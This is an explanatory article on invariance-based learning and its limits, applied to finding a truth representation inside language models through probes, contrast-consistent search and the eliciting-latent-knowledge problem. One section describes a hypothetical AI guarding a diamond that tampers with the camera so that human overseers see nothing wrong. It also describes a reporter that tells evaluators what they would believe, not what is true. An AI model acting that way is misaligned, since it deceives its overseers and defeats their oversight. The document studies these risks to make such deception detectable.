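# Spurious features that stay invariant across every available environment

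## Environments, invariance and the search for what a model knows

Invariance-based learning is a family of methods in statistics and machine learning for distinguishing the causes of an outcome from its mere correlates. A researcher gathers data on the same variables from several sources, such as different hospitals or countries, and keeps the features whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them. These methods can't rule out a spurious feature if its relation to the outcome is also the same in every available source. The problem is most pressing today in research on language models, where researchers want to determine from a model's inner workings whether it represents a statement as true. They can mistake a closely related feature, such as whether a human judge would believe the statement, for truth.

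The standard illustration uses photographs of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show sand, so a program can learn to label them quite well from the ground alone. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagined such a program failing on cows at the beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, found this failure in a commercial image recogniser, which identified a cow in an Alpine pasture with 99% confidence but did not list a cow for a beach scene that contained one. They then measured the effect using pictures from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. Their classifier mislabelled 19% of the animal pictures from the locations used in training and 41% of those from new locations in the same region.

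Larger models have not solved the problem. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match images to text. One test used pictures of cars pasted onto urban or rural backgrounds with a second misleading cue, such as a traffic light or a cow. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with performance on ImageNet, the usual test of image recognition, but only 0.05 with accuracy on the hardest group of car pictures.

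The *target* is the quantity to predict, here the label "cow" or "camel". A *cause* of the target helps determine it, as the animal's shape determines the label a person writes down. A *correlate* varies with the target but doesn't necessarily determine it, as with grass. An *environment* is a setting or data source with its own distribution over the same variables, and an *invariant feature* is one whose relation to the target is the same in every environment considered. Arjovsky and colleagues use two environments in their example. In one country, 80% of the cow pictures show pasture, and in another, 90% do. Grass predicts cows in both, but not equally well, and that difference is the evidence against relying on grass. Shuffling the two collections together, as is common in machine learning, removes this evidence.

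### Two ways to use environments

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction. They assume that a change of environment may alter anything except the way in which the target arises from its direct causes. In symbols, there is a set of features $S^*$ such that in every environment $e$

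$$Y^e = g(X^e_{S^*}, \varepsilon^e),$$

where $Y$ is the target, $X_{S^*}$ stands for the features in the set, the function $g$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon$ never change, and the noise is independent of those features. The researcher takes every subset $S$ of the candidate features and tests whether the conditional distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$ (how the target is spread among cases that share the same values of those features) is equal across environments. Usually several subsets pass. The procedure reports their intersection, meaning the features that all the passing subsets have in common.

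Suppose the candidate features are shape and background, and shape fully determines the label. Cows appear in 50% of the photographs from the first country and 70% from the second. The background matches the animal, grass for cows and sand for camels, 80% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second. There are four subsets to test. The empty set fails because the share of cows differs between the countries. Background alone fails because a green photograph shows a cow 80% of the time in the first country and about 95% in the second. Shape alone passes, and so does shape with background, because the background adds no information once the shape is known. Shape is the only feature common to both passing sets, so the procedure returns shape. If the two countries had equal shares of cows, the empty set would also have passed, and the procedure would have returned no features.

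If each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant set with probability at most $\alpha$, the intersection contains only features in $S^*$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This is because $S^*$ passes its own test with at least that probability, and whenever it passes, the intersection is a subset of it. With only one environment the procedure selects no features, and adding environments can only increase what is identifiable in principle.

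Conclusions drawn from invariance depend on the assumption about the target, which Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, restates as the condition that no environment intervenes on the target's own mechanism. They also depend on the tests used. In Patel's experiments, two natural test designs rejected truly invariant sets 49% and 100% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%.

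Testing subsets also presupposes a list of meaningful features. A photograph supplies only pixels, and no single pixel makes an animal a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore let the program learn its own features, in a method they named invariant risk minimisation. A representation $\Phi$ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. The aim is a representation on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment:

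$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

Here $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. The sum rewards accuracy, and the constraint rules out representations like "green or beige", for which the best classifiers in the two countries would give different odds of "cow". For the usual measures of error, the constraint requires the average value of the target given the features to be the same in every environment. Peters and colleagues set a stricter condition, that the whole conditional distribution be the same.

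To test their method, Arjovsky and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits. They labelled each image by whether its digit was low or high, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicted the label correctly 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, which made it the better predictor in both. In the test environment it matched only 10% of the time. A program that minimises its training error will therefore rely on colour and fail in the test environment. The only sign in the training data that colour is unreliable is the difference between its 80% and 90% match rates.

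The constraint is hard to optimise, so in practice they replaced it with a penalty. The principle has held up better than the resulting algorithm. According to later criticism collected by Patel, the penalty need not capture the intended invariance, and the reported gains over ordinary training often do not replicate.

### Looking for truth inside a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict text that people wrote, then usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers. Neither stage trains the model directly for truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that imitation can teach a model common misconceptions, and that high ratings can reward errors that raters miss. An obvious remedy would be to label every answer true or false and train on the labels.

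Even specialists cannot supply those labels for every question. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and graded the answers against solutions from the experts who contributed the problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The organisers had first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, until the experts rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. Training a model on the original solutions would have taught it to give wrong answers to those problems.

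*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to deal with the missing labels. In *easy-to-hard generalisation*, researchers train on questions that people can label and rely on the result for questions that people cannot. *Unsupervised elicitation* uses no labels. One version searches the model for something that has the properties truth should have. Both approaches try to find the model's *latent knowledge*, which is what it represents about the world, whether or not its outputs express it.

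Researchers usually look for what a model knows in its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict a property such as truth from these numbers. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, describe probes as a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time. Their simplest probe reads a single layer at the last token (roughly, the last word) and has 3,584 weights for a model with 7 billion parameters. For their truth task, they built pairs of statements that differ only in the answer. For example, one statement correctly places Bruce Darnell in the United States Army, and the other places him in the Marine Corps. They measured each probe's error as how often it ranks a random false statement above a random true one. With a million labels, a more elaborate probe that reads every layer had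 an error of 18% on the smallest model in one family and 5.6% on the largest.

So probes can more easily read truth from larger models, or at least something that coincides with truth on biographical facts of this kind. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the direction separating true from false statements in the activations depends on the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt.

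### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, a method that, unlike Wu and Wei's probes, does not need labels. It relies on the logical fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear-cut question.

It begins with *contrast pairs*. For the question "Are cats mammals?", the researcher writes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No", and records the model's activations on each. The two texts differ in their last word and in their truth, and only the second difference is of interest. The researcher therefore subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts, which removes most of what the last word alone contributes. A linear probe then turns each text's activations into a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the text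 is true. Write $p^+$ for the number it gives the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to make the sum of two terms small, on average over all the pairs:

$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 \;+\; \min\{p^+,\,p^-\}^2.$$

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything also makes it zero, so this term is useless on its own. The second term, the confidence loss, is small when at least one of the two texts gets a probability near zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while the probe that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Neither term depends on which text is true, so a consistent probe that swapped all of its verdicts would have the same loss. The method therefore sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is the true one.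 In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues labelled the groups in whichever way gave the higher accuracy.

The method did respectably on the models of 2022, averaging 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, against 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to try to mislead the models. This had little effect on most of them, but one dropped from 80.4% to 70.9% when asked directly, while the accuracy of the method's probe on its activations held steady. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model retained knowledge its answers didn't reflect. Burns and colleagues found that correctly answered questions in the same position had a similar effect, so the drop may just reflect an unfamiliar prompt.

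Whether cats are mammals does not depend on how someone words the question, so different prompt styles can serve as environments, as can different characters that the prompt assigns to the model. Burns and colleagues used around nine prompt wordings per dataset, and their probe's accuracy varied about half as much across wordings as the accuracy of the models' direct answers. A researcher can therefore search for a feature that is consistent under negation, confident, and stable across prompts and characters.

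### The camera and the diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had already used a thought experiment to illustrate the question of whether such a list of requirements is enough. They worked at the Alignment Research Center, a research group concerned with the safety of advanced AI.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People can watch the room through a camera, but they cannot follow the complicated sequences of actions the machinery uses to stop thieves. So the system includes a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge the forecast footage, and the system carries out plans whose footage looks good. One such plan might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief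 has taken the real one. People looking at the footage see nothing wrong, but the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere to forecast that footage correctly.

The natural fix is to add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter only where they are sure of the answer. They might train it on a vault run by a weak AI whose tampering attempts are obvious to everybody, then rely again on easy-to-hard generalisation, hoping that the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI takes over.

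Two different reporters would get perfect scores in that training. An *honest reporter* answers with what the model itself takes to be true. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the honest reporter finds the diamond among those points and translates its location into terms people use, such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator. An *evaluation simulator* answers with what its evaluator would conclude from the footage and the list of actions, which are all the evaluator sees. When the evaluator is human, they call it the human simulator. Both of their terms are still in use, for instance in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). The two reporters give the same answers to the easy questions, so they have the same training loss. If the people who write the labels make mistakes, the evaluation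 simulator even has a lower loss, because it reproduces those mistakes. The reporters' answers differ only when the tampering is too subtle for the evaluator to notice, which is when an honest answer matters most.

A feature that tracks what an evaluator would believe could have every property that Burns and colleagues searched for, although they expected few features other than truth to meet their consistency requirements. It could be consistent and confident, because an evaluator who accepts a statement will normally reject its negation and will often be confident about both. It could also be stable across prompts, because rewording a question need not change the evaluator's mind. And it would agree with the truth on every question that people can check.

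## Why a correlate that never varies cannot be ruled out

A feature that tracks an evaluator's beliefs can be a *stable correlate*, which is an unintended feature that has the same relation to the target in every observed environment. It can be proved in a few lines that more data from the same environments won't distinguish it from the intended feature.

Call the wanted feature $A$, the correlate $B$ and the target $Y$. Suppose that in every observed environment $e$ the two features have the same joint distribution with the target:

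$$P^e(A=x,\,Y=y)=P^e(B=x,\,Y=y)\quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

A method that compares features gives each feature $Z$ a score, computed from its joint distributions with the target in environments 1 to $n$:

$$s(Z)=F\big(P^1(Z,Y),\dots,P^n(Z,Y)\big).$$

The inputs to $F$ are the same for $A$ as for $B$, so $s(A)=s(B)$. This holds whether $F$ measures average accuracy, accuracy in the worst environment, invariance, or some mixture of these. More examples would improve the estimates of each $P^e$, but the estimates for $A$ and $B$ would still approach the same values. Adding environments would not help either if the equality held in all of them.

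Scoring both features together instead of separately can help only if swapping $A$ and $B$ changes the joint distribution of $A$, $B$ and $Y$. The swap changes nothing when $A$ and $B$ are equal in every example, but it can also change nothing when one feature is a cause of the target and the other an effect. Suppose $A$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, $Y$ copies $A$ with a 10% error rate, and $B$ copies $Y$ with a 10% error rate. The joint distribution is then the same with $A$ and $B$ swapped. Two features are *tied* if they cannot be distinguished using the available environments.

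The proof covers only the observed environments, and tied features may behave differently elsewhere. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) constructs a continuous family of environments in which a feature's relation to the target is the same across infinitely many of them but changes in others.

### Truth and belief in a truth table

Let $T$ stand for "true" and $B$ for "believed by people". Together they give four kinds of statement, and each column on the right shows which kinds a given rule would accept.

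| Statement | $T$ | $B$ | Rule "$T$" | Rule "$B$" | Rule "$T$ and $B$" | Rule "$T$ or $B$" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals | yes | yes | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Cats are reptiles | no | no | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Goldfish can remember things for months | yes | no | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon | no | yes | reject | accept | reject | accept |

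Suppose the training data contain only statements like the two about cats, all with correct labels. A rule has to give an answer for each of the four kinds of statement, so there are $2^4=16$ possible rules. The data fix the answers for two kinds and leave the other two open, so $2^2=4$ rules fit perfectly, the four in the table. Rewriting the statements in fifty prompt styles would create fifty environments, but the same four rules would still fit all of them.

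Only a *disagreement case*, an input on which tied features take different values, can reduce the number of rules that fit. Adding the goldfish statement with the label "true" removes "$B$" and "$T$ and $B$", because both label it false. The rule "$T$ or $B$" still fits, and a model that learned it would label every popular misconception true. Adding the Great Wall statement with the label "false" removes "$T$ or $B$" and leaves only "$T$". If the researcher had added the Great Wall statement alone, "$T$ and $B$" would have survived, which labels as false every truth that people don't believe. The researcher therefore needs both kinds of disagreement case to leave only "$T$".

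One kind would be enough if a researcher assumed that the model learned a single feature and not a combination. I see no good reason to assume this by default, since combinations can arise naturally. For example, a grader who gives credit only for answers that are correct and that they can follow is applying something close to "$T$ and $B$".

The number of rules that fit the data grows quickly with the number of believers. Suppose there are two believers, such as the general public and a specialist. Each statement is true or false, believed or not by the public, and believed or not by the specialist, which makes eight kinds of statement. If truth and both beliefs always agree in the data, the researcher observes two of the eight kinds, and $2^6=64$ rules fit. With three believers, $2^{14}=16{,}384$ rules fit. To single out "$T$" among all 64 rules, the researcher needs correctly labelled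 examples of each of the six missing kinds. If the only candidates are truth and each belief on its own, one statement on which the truth differs from both beliefs is enough.

Disagreement cases need correct labels, but they are the cases people are most likely to mislabel. Suppose the labelers share the misconception about goldfish and mark the statement false. The new example then removes "$T$" and "$T$ or $B$" and keeps "$B$" and "$T$ and $B$", which leaves the researcher worse off than without the example.

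### Splitting two features and naming the true one

Cases where truth and belief differ are useful even without labels. Suppose a researcher adds many statements like the ones about goldfish and the Great Wall, leaves them unlabelled, and searches a model's activations for features that are consistent under negation. The search might now find two features, one for truth and one for belief, where it previously found one. Both would group the statements about cats as before, but they would differ on the statements about goldfish and the Great Wall.

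A method that separates two features has not shown which of them is truth, because swapping their names would leave every fact in the data the same. Contrast-consistent search already doesn't determine which of its two groups of answers is the true one, and splitting the features this way leaves the researcher with a second choice to make without help from the method.

To identify the true feature, the researcher needs to know something about how truth and belief differ. If these are the only candidates, one reliable label for a case where the two differ is enough to decide between them. Someone who has tested the memory of goldfish, for example, can supply such a label. The researcher can also use knowledge of how an environment was made. If a new environment is known to have changed what the believer thinks but not the facts, then the feature that changed is belief.

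Invariance-based methods use variation in the data to separate features, and they identify which feature to keep by assuming that no environment alters the target's own mechanism. But this assumption concerns the target as recorded, so it can select the wrong feature when the goal is to find truth. Suppose people write the labels, and are wrong about 5% of the statements in one environment and 20% in another. Truth matches the labels 95% of the time in the first and 80% in the second, while the labellers' own belief matches them every time in both, so a test of invariance would reject truth and keep belief.

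### Coloured digits with and without the clue

When labels contain random errors, no rule fits perfectly, but some are more accurate than others. The coloured digits show how the argument applies in this case. Shape matches the label 75% of the time, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% at test.

In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues reported that ordinary training, which minimises the error on all the training data, reached 17.1% accuracy at test. Invariant risk minimisation reached 66.9%, fairly close to the 75% maximum for any rule based on shape. These figures overstate the method's advantage because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for invariant risk minimisation partly by their accuracy in the test environment. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020)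 instead chose the settings using held-out data from the training environments, and the two methods performed about equally, with 10.1% for invariant risk minimisation and 10.0% for ordinary training. When they used the test environment to choose the settings, the figures were 65.2% and 30.0%.

The evidence against relying on colour is that it predicts the label at different rates in the two training environments. But a researcher who tunes the method for training accuracy will tend to pick settings that ignore this difference, because those settings are more accurate in training.

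In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) kept colour's average match rate at 80% and widened the gap in that rate between the two training environments. Invariant risk minimisation did better than chance once the gap reached about 5 percentage points, and improved as the gap grew. They found a similar result with sentences from film reviews. They ended most positive sentences with a full stop and most negative ones with an exclamation mark, at the same 80% and 90% rates, then reversed the pattern at test. Ordinary training scored 30.4% and invariant risk minimisation 61.4%, about the same as a model trained on sentences without the misleading punctuation.

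Choe and colleagues note that no algorithm can tell the two correlations apart when there is no gap. This would happen, for example, if colour's match rate were 90% in both training environments and everything else were unchanged.

| Rule | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow colour, original version | 80% | 90% | 10% |
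| Follow colour, altered version | 90% | 90% | 10% |

In the altered version, colour is an invariant feature by definition. Shape, colour, and the two together now all satisfy the constraint in invariant risk minimisation, so the method selects whichever gives the lowest training error. Using both does, but when shape and colour point to different labels, colour is right three times out of four in training, so the best classifier always predicts the label that colour indicates. It scores 90% in training and 10% at test, whereas a classifier using only shape would have scored 75% in both.

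The altered data fit two accounts of how they were generated, so this is not the algorithm's fault. In one, the shape determines the label with 25% errors, and the label determines the colour with 10% errors. In the other, the colour determines the label with 10% errors, and the label determines the shape with 25% errors. Under either account, both shape and colour match the label in 67.5% of images, only colour in 22.5%, only shape in 7.5% and neither in 2.5%. If the second account were true, following colour would be correct, and a new environment might well scramble the shapes instead.

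*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) compares two datasets. In the first, the original coloured digits, shape is the cause of the label. In the second, colour is the cause and matches the label 85% of the time, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 70% in the other and 10% at test. When the two training environments are merged, both datasets have the same distribution, with shape matching the label 75% of the time and colour 85%, so a method that sees only the merged data has no basis for treating the two datasets differently. Ordinary training scored 14.5% at test when shape was the cause and 80.1% when colour was. EIIL, which tries to infer environments from merged data, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 67.2% and 17.8%. Invariant risk minimisation, which received the real environments, scored 66.4% and 84.7%.

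Each method without environments had a built-in bias that happened to suit one world. Lin and colleagues proved that the problem extends beyond the digits. In their setting, any merged distribution could also have come from another process with different invariant features. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives a corresponding result for graph data. With the altered digits, invariant risk minimisation is in the same position as the methods trained on merged data, because its two environments are copies of each other and knowing which one an image came from adds no information.

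A correlate can cause errors even when it varies slightly. In another experiment, Choe and colleagues kept colour's match rates at 80% and 90% and also varied shape's match rate between environments. When shape varied by 5 points, invariant risk minimisation still reached 70.4% accuracy at test. When shape varied by 10 points, the same amount as colour, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. With still larger variation in shape, it declined towards the level of ordinary training. So in practice the method relies on whichever feature varies less, and it can fail when the wanted feature is only slightly less stable than the spurious one.

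### An empty answer or an unmarked guess

When two features always agree, invariant causal prediction returns neither. Suppose truth ($T$) and belief ($B$) agree in every example, and the environments differ in their share of true statements, so the empty set fails the invariance test. The sets $\{T\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{T,B\}$ all pass. Because $\{T\}$ and $\{B\}$ share no member, the intersection of the passing sets is empty.

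Returning the empty set is safe, but it doesn't show why the answer is empty. When the procedure is given shape and colour as ready-made features of the original coloured digits, it returns the empty set even though the environments distinguish shape from colour. This happens because the two labels are about equally common in both environments, so the empty set passes. The list of passing sets is more informative than their intersection, since only the empty set and $\{\text{shape}\}$ pass in the original version, while all four sets pass in the altered version.

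Something similar happens with real data. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, looked for the causes of national fertility rates among nine candidates, using six continents as environments. Three sets of candidates passed the invariance test. One contained only the mortality rate of children under five. The other two contained the infant mortality rate together with various economic and social measures, such as imports and the share of people living in cities. The two mortality rates are highly correlated and can often stand in for each other, so the intersection of the three sets was empty.

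Heinze-Deml and colleagues recovered some of the lost information with *defining sets*. A defining set shares at least one member with every passing set, and has no smaller subset that does the same. The two mortality rates form such a set. The true set of causes passes its test with at least 90% probability here. Given the method's other assumptions, at least one of the two rates is therefore a cause with at least that probability, but the data don't determine which. When the researchers used the passing models to predict fertility in Nigeria, changing either rate alone had no consistent effect, because some models left that rate out, but all the models predicted higher fertility when both mortality rates were higher.

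*On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (Li and Goeman, 2024) takes this further by putting a lower bound on the number of true causes in any set of candidate variables. In one simulation with ten candidates and a confidence level of 80%, the original procedure identified only one cause. The bound showed that a certain group of four variables contained at least three causes, but not which three.

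A government that plans to reduce all child mortality may only need to know that one of the two rates matters. The equivalent conclusion for truth and belief is that at least one of them explains the labels. That is little help to someone who wants the truth about statements on which the two differ.

Invariant risk minimisation cannot return an empty answer of this kind, because it has to produce one predictor. Kamath and colleagues show that the one with the lowest training error can be the wrong choice even when the training environments reveal every invariance. In their example, two features each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and in every environment the average value of the target given either feature is 0.3 times that feature. The first feature has the same distribution in every environment. The second is 0 more often in some environments than in others, and a value of 0 gives no information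 about the target. If the second feature is seldom 0 in the training environments, it gives the lower error there, so the method selects it. In a new environment where that feature is almost always 0, the chosen predictor is nearly useless, while the one based on the first feature works as well as before.

The output would not indicate that another feature had passed. The same problem arises if a researcher trains a probe only on statements for which truth and belief agree. The probe can reach perfect accuracy in every environment by computing any of the four rules in the truth table, so its accuracy would not show which rule it computes.

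## What truth can be confused with inside a language model

To separate truth from belief, a researcher has to know whose belief is correlated with truth. The truth table covered only what people in general believe, but a language model may also represent the views of many others, as well as features that are not beliefs at all. If the researcher overlooks one of these rivals to truth, the environments may separate truth from popular opinion but leave truth correlated with something else. There are six main rivals.

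| Rival to truth | Why a text predictor would represent it | A case where it differs from truth |
|---|---|---|
| What most people believe | Most text on a subject repeats it | The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon |
| What experts believe | Textbooks and articles follow it | Doctors long blamed most stomach ulcers on stress |
| What the labeller would mark true | Reviews and exam marking follow such judgements, and later training on ratings rewards matching them | A program with a flaw that the labeller misses |
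| What a character in the prompt thinks | It predicts what the character will say next | The Sun orbits the Earth, according to Aristotle |
| What a typical truthful author would write | Careful authors share a style and many claims | A hoax written like an encyclopedia article |
| What sounds plausible | Likely claims are more common in text than unlikely ones | In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday (true, but it sounds wrong) |

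### A model of many authors

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explains why predicting text should lead a model to represent authors' beliefs. The people who wrote the training text disagree, but a single document usually has one author, who mostly keeps to one view. An author who offers evidence that rutabagas are sentient probably holds other unusual opinions. To predict the rest of that document, a model has to estimate what the author thinks, and the facts about rutabagas help little.

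Andreas demonstrated the idea with an invented encyclopedia. Type A authors accept one set of propositions, type B authors accept another, and type O authors accept both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions that its author accepts, without naming the author's type. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles and then used it to generate new ones. Of the new articles, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% fitted type B and the rest fitted only type O, close to the equal shares in the training data. A linear probe on the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. Setting the initial state to the average for type A articles made the network produce type A text 89% of the time.

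Features that track what each type of author accepts were useful to the network, but a truth feature was not, because nothing in this encyclopedia depends on which propositions are true. A feature for "a type A author would accept this" could be confident and consistent under negation, so a search for those properties might return it.

Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to have any beliefs when it is trained on such text, and that beliefs belong only to the authors it models in a given context. This complicates the idea of an honest reporter, because what the model treats as true might depend on which author it is imitating.

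The same thing happens to some extent in real models. The benchmark TruthfulQA consists of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. As Andreas recounts, its creators found that models answered about 38% of the questions truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The prompts gave no information about the test questions, so the models must already have had better answers than the ones they gave by default.

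### Truthful authors as a type

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn to separate truth from falsehood by recognising truthful authors. A health agency and a good newspaper, for example, are both mostly right, and they share a formal style and many claims. A model can group them into a *persona*, a type of speaker with its own beliefs, and use that persona to predict what such a speaker would say about a new subject.

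If this persona hypothesis is correct, a model should select a persona before it answers. Joshi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, and trained a probe to predict from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 65%, modestly better than chance. Alpaca had not yet written its answer, so the probe could not have detected whether that answer was true. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it detected the question's style or false assumptions in the question.

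They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on 164 factually unrelated ones. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% after. Training on untruthful answers lowered the figure to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia did not raise it. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality can't teach a model that one day's weather doesn't reflect the climate, so the training probably changed which kind of speaker Alpaca imitated. Part of the gain may instead come from learning to answer "no", which is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although untruthful training lowered it to 31%.

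In the third experiment, which controlled the training text completely, Joshi and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic written by invented authors. Each operator had a correct and an incorrect meaning, so the same operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 or 1. In one version, some authors were right about nearly all the operators and others were wrong about nearly all of them. A model trained on this text answered correctly for a reliable author, even on an operator it had never seen that author use. In the other version, each of the main authors was right about a different half of the operators, so there was no reliable type to learn. The model then tended to give wrong answers even for the most truthful new author, because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about the operator being tested.

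Probes on the first model could recover both the correct and the incorrect answer, whichever author the prompt named. The model apparently computed both answers and then selected one. A researcher looking inside such a model would find the truth alongside what an unreliable author would say.

Joshi and colleagues caution that they have shown only that some features group truthful authors together, and that these features may be spurious. They also define truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in a field accept, so their results distinguish truth from popular misconceptions but not from expert belief. They add that, on their hypothesis, truthfulness would not extend to contexts where the training text contains no truthful statements. Those are the cases where people most want a model's latent knowledge. When GPT-6 Astra correctly solved physics problems that the contributing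 experts had got wrong, a feature for what a typical truthful author would write might well have favoured the experts' solutions.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, calculated how much a text predictor gains by keeping track of truth. In their artificial text, each example makes two claims. With probability $\rho$ both are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that uses the first claim to work out which kind of example it is reading predicts the second one better. With a large number of possible answers, the average saving is

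$$H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits per example. This is one bit when half the examples are correct and only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, their small model eventually developed a linear truth feature, long after it had memorised the facts.

Real models also seem to treat falsehoods as likely to occur together. Ravfogel and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B gave the correct ending of a factual statement about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. But in their artificial text, the "correct" answer for a subject is just the one that appears most often with it. If most authors shared a misconception, the same mechanism would mark it as true.

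### What sounds right and what the model endorses

Plausibility and truth overlap so heavily that few datasets separate them. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) studied a related confusion in how models judge arguments. For example, "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is logically valid, but its conclusion is false. It found one direction in a model's activations that controlled judgements of validity and another that controlled judgements of plausibility, and the arrangement of the activations suggested that the two partly coincide. If models mix plausibility with something as formal as validity, they may well mix it with truth too. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) acknowledge in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that their truth probes may track coherence or how likely a statement is to appear in text.

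A probe can also follow the model's judgement when that judgement is wrong. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that after a model is trained on synthetic documents that assert a false claim, its activations for that claim resemble those for true statements. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) collected cases in which a model endorses its wrong answers or rejects its right ones. Probes trained to detect correct answers often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones.

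This is a failure if the probe is meant to check facts about the world, but a probe meant to find the model's latent knowledge may be working correctly when it marks as true a false statement that the model represents as true. The researcher has to choose between these purposes before choosing disagreement cases, because such a statement needs the label "false" for the first purpose and "true" for the second.

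### Paraphrases, templates, topics and languages

Researchers usually create more environments by varying a statement's wording, the prompt template around it, its topic or its language. A variation helps distinguish truth from belief only if it changes the relationship between them, which paraphrasing seldom does.

EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its work openly, added paraphrases to the ideas behind contrast-consistent search in a method named VINC-S. It looks for a direction $w$ of length one in the model's activations that maximises

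$$w^{\top}\big(\alpha A_{\text{conf}}+\beta A_{\text{inv}}+\gamma A_{\text{cons}}+\sigma A_{\text{sup}}\big)w.$$

The direction gives each statement a score. The first term rewards scores that differ widely between statements, and the second penalises scores that differ between paraphrases of the same statement. The third rewards opposite scores for a statement and its negation, and the fourth uses any available labels to separate true statements from false ones. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ set each term's importance.

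EleutherAI justified the paraphrase term on the grounds that a logically consistent person would give a statement and its rewordings roughly the same credence. A consistent person who is wrong does this too. Suppose one direction scores each true statement +1 and each false one −1, with the signs reversed for negations, and a second direction does the same for believed and disbelieved statements. If half of the statements are true and half are believed, the first term is $2\alpha$ for both directions, the second is 0 and the third is $2\gamma$. Both directions therefore total $2\alpha+2\gamma$, even if truth and belief disagree about many of the statements. Only the labels can then favour truth, and only if they are right about statements where the two differ. If the activations vary more strongly with one of the features, the unlabelled terms favour that feature, whether or not it is truth.

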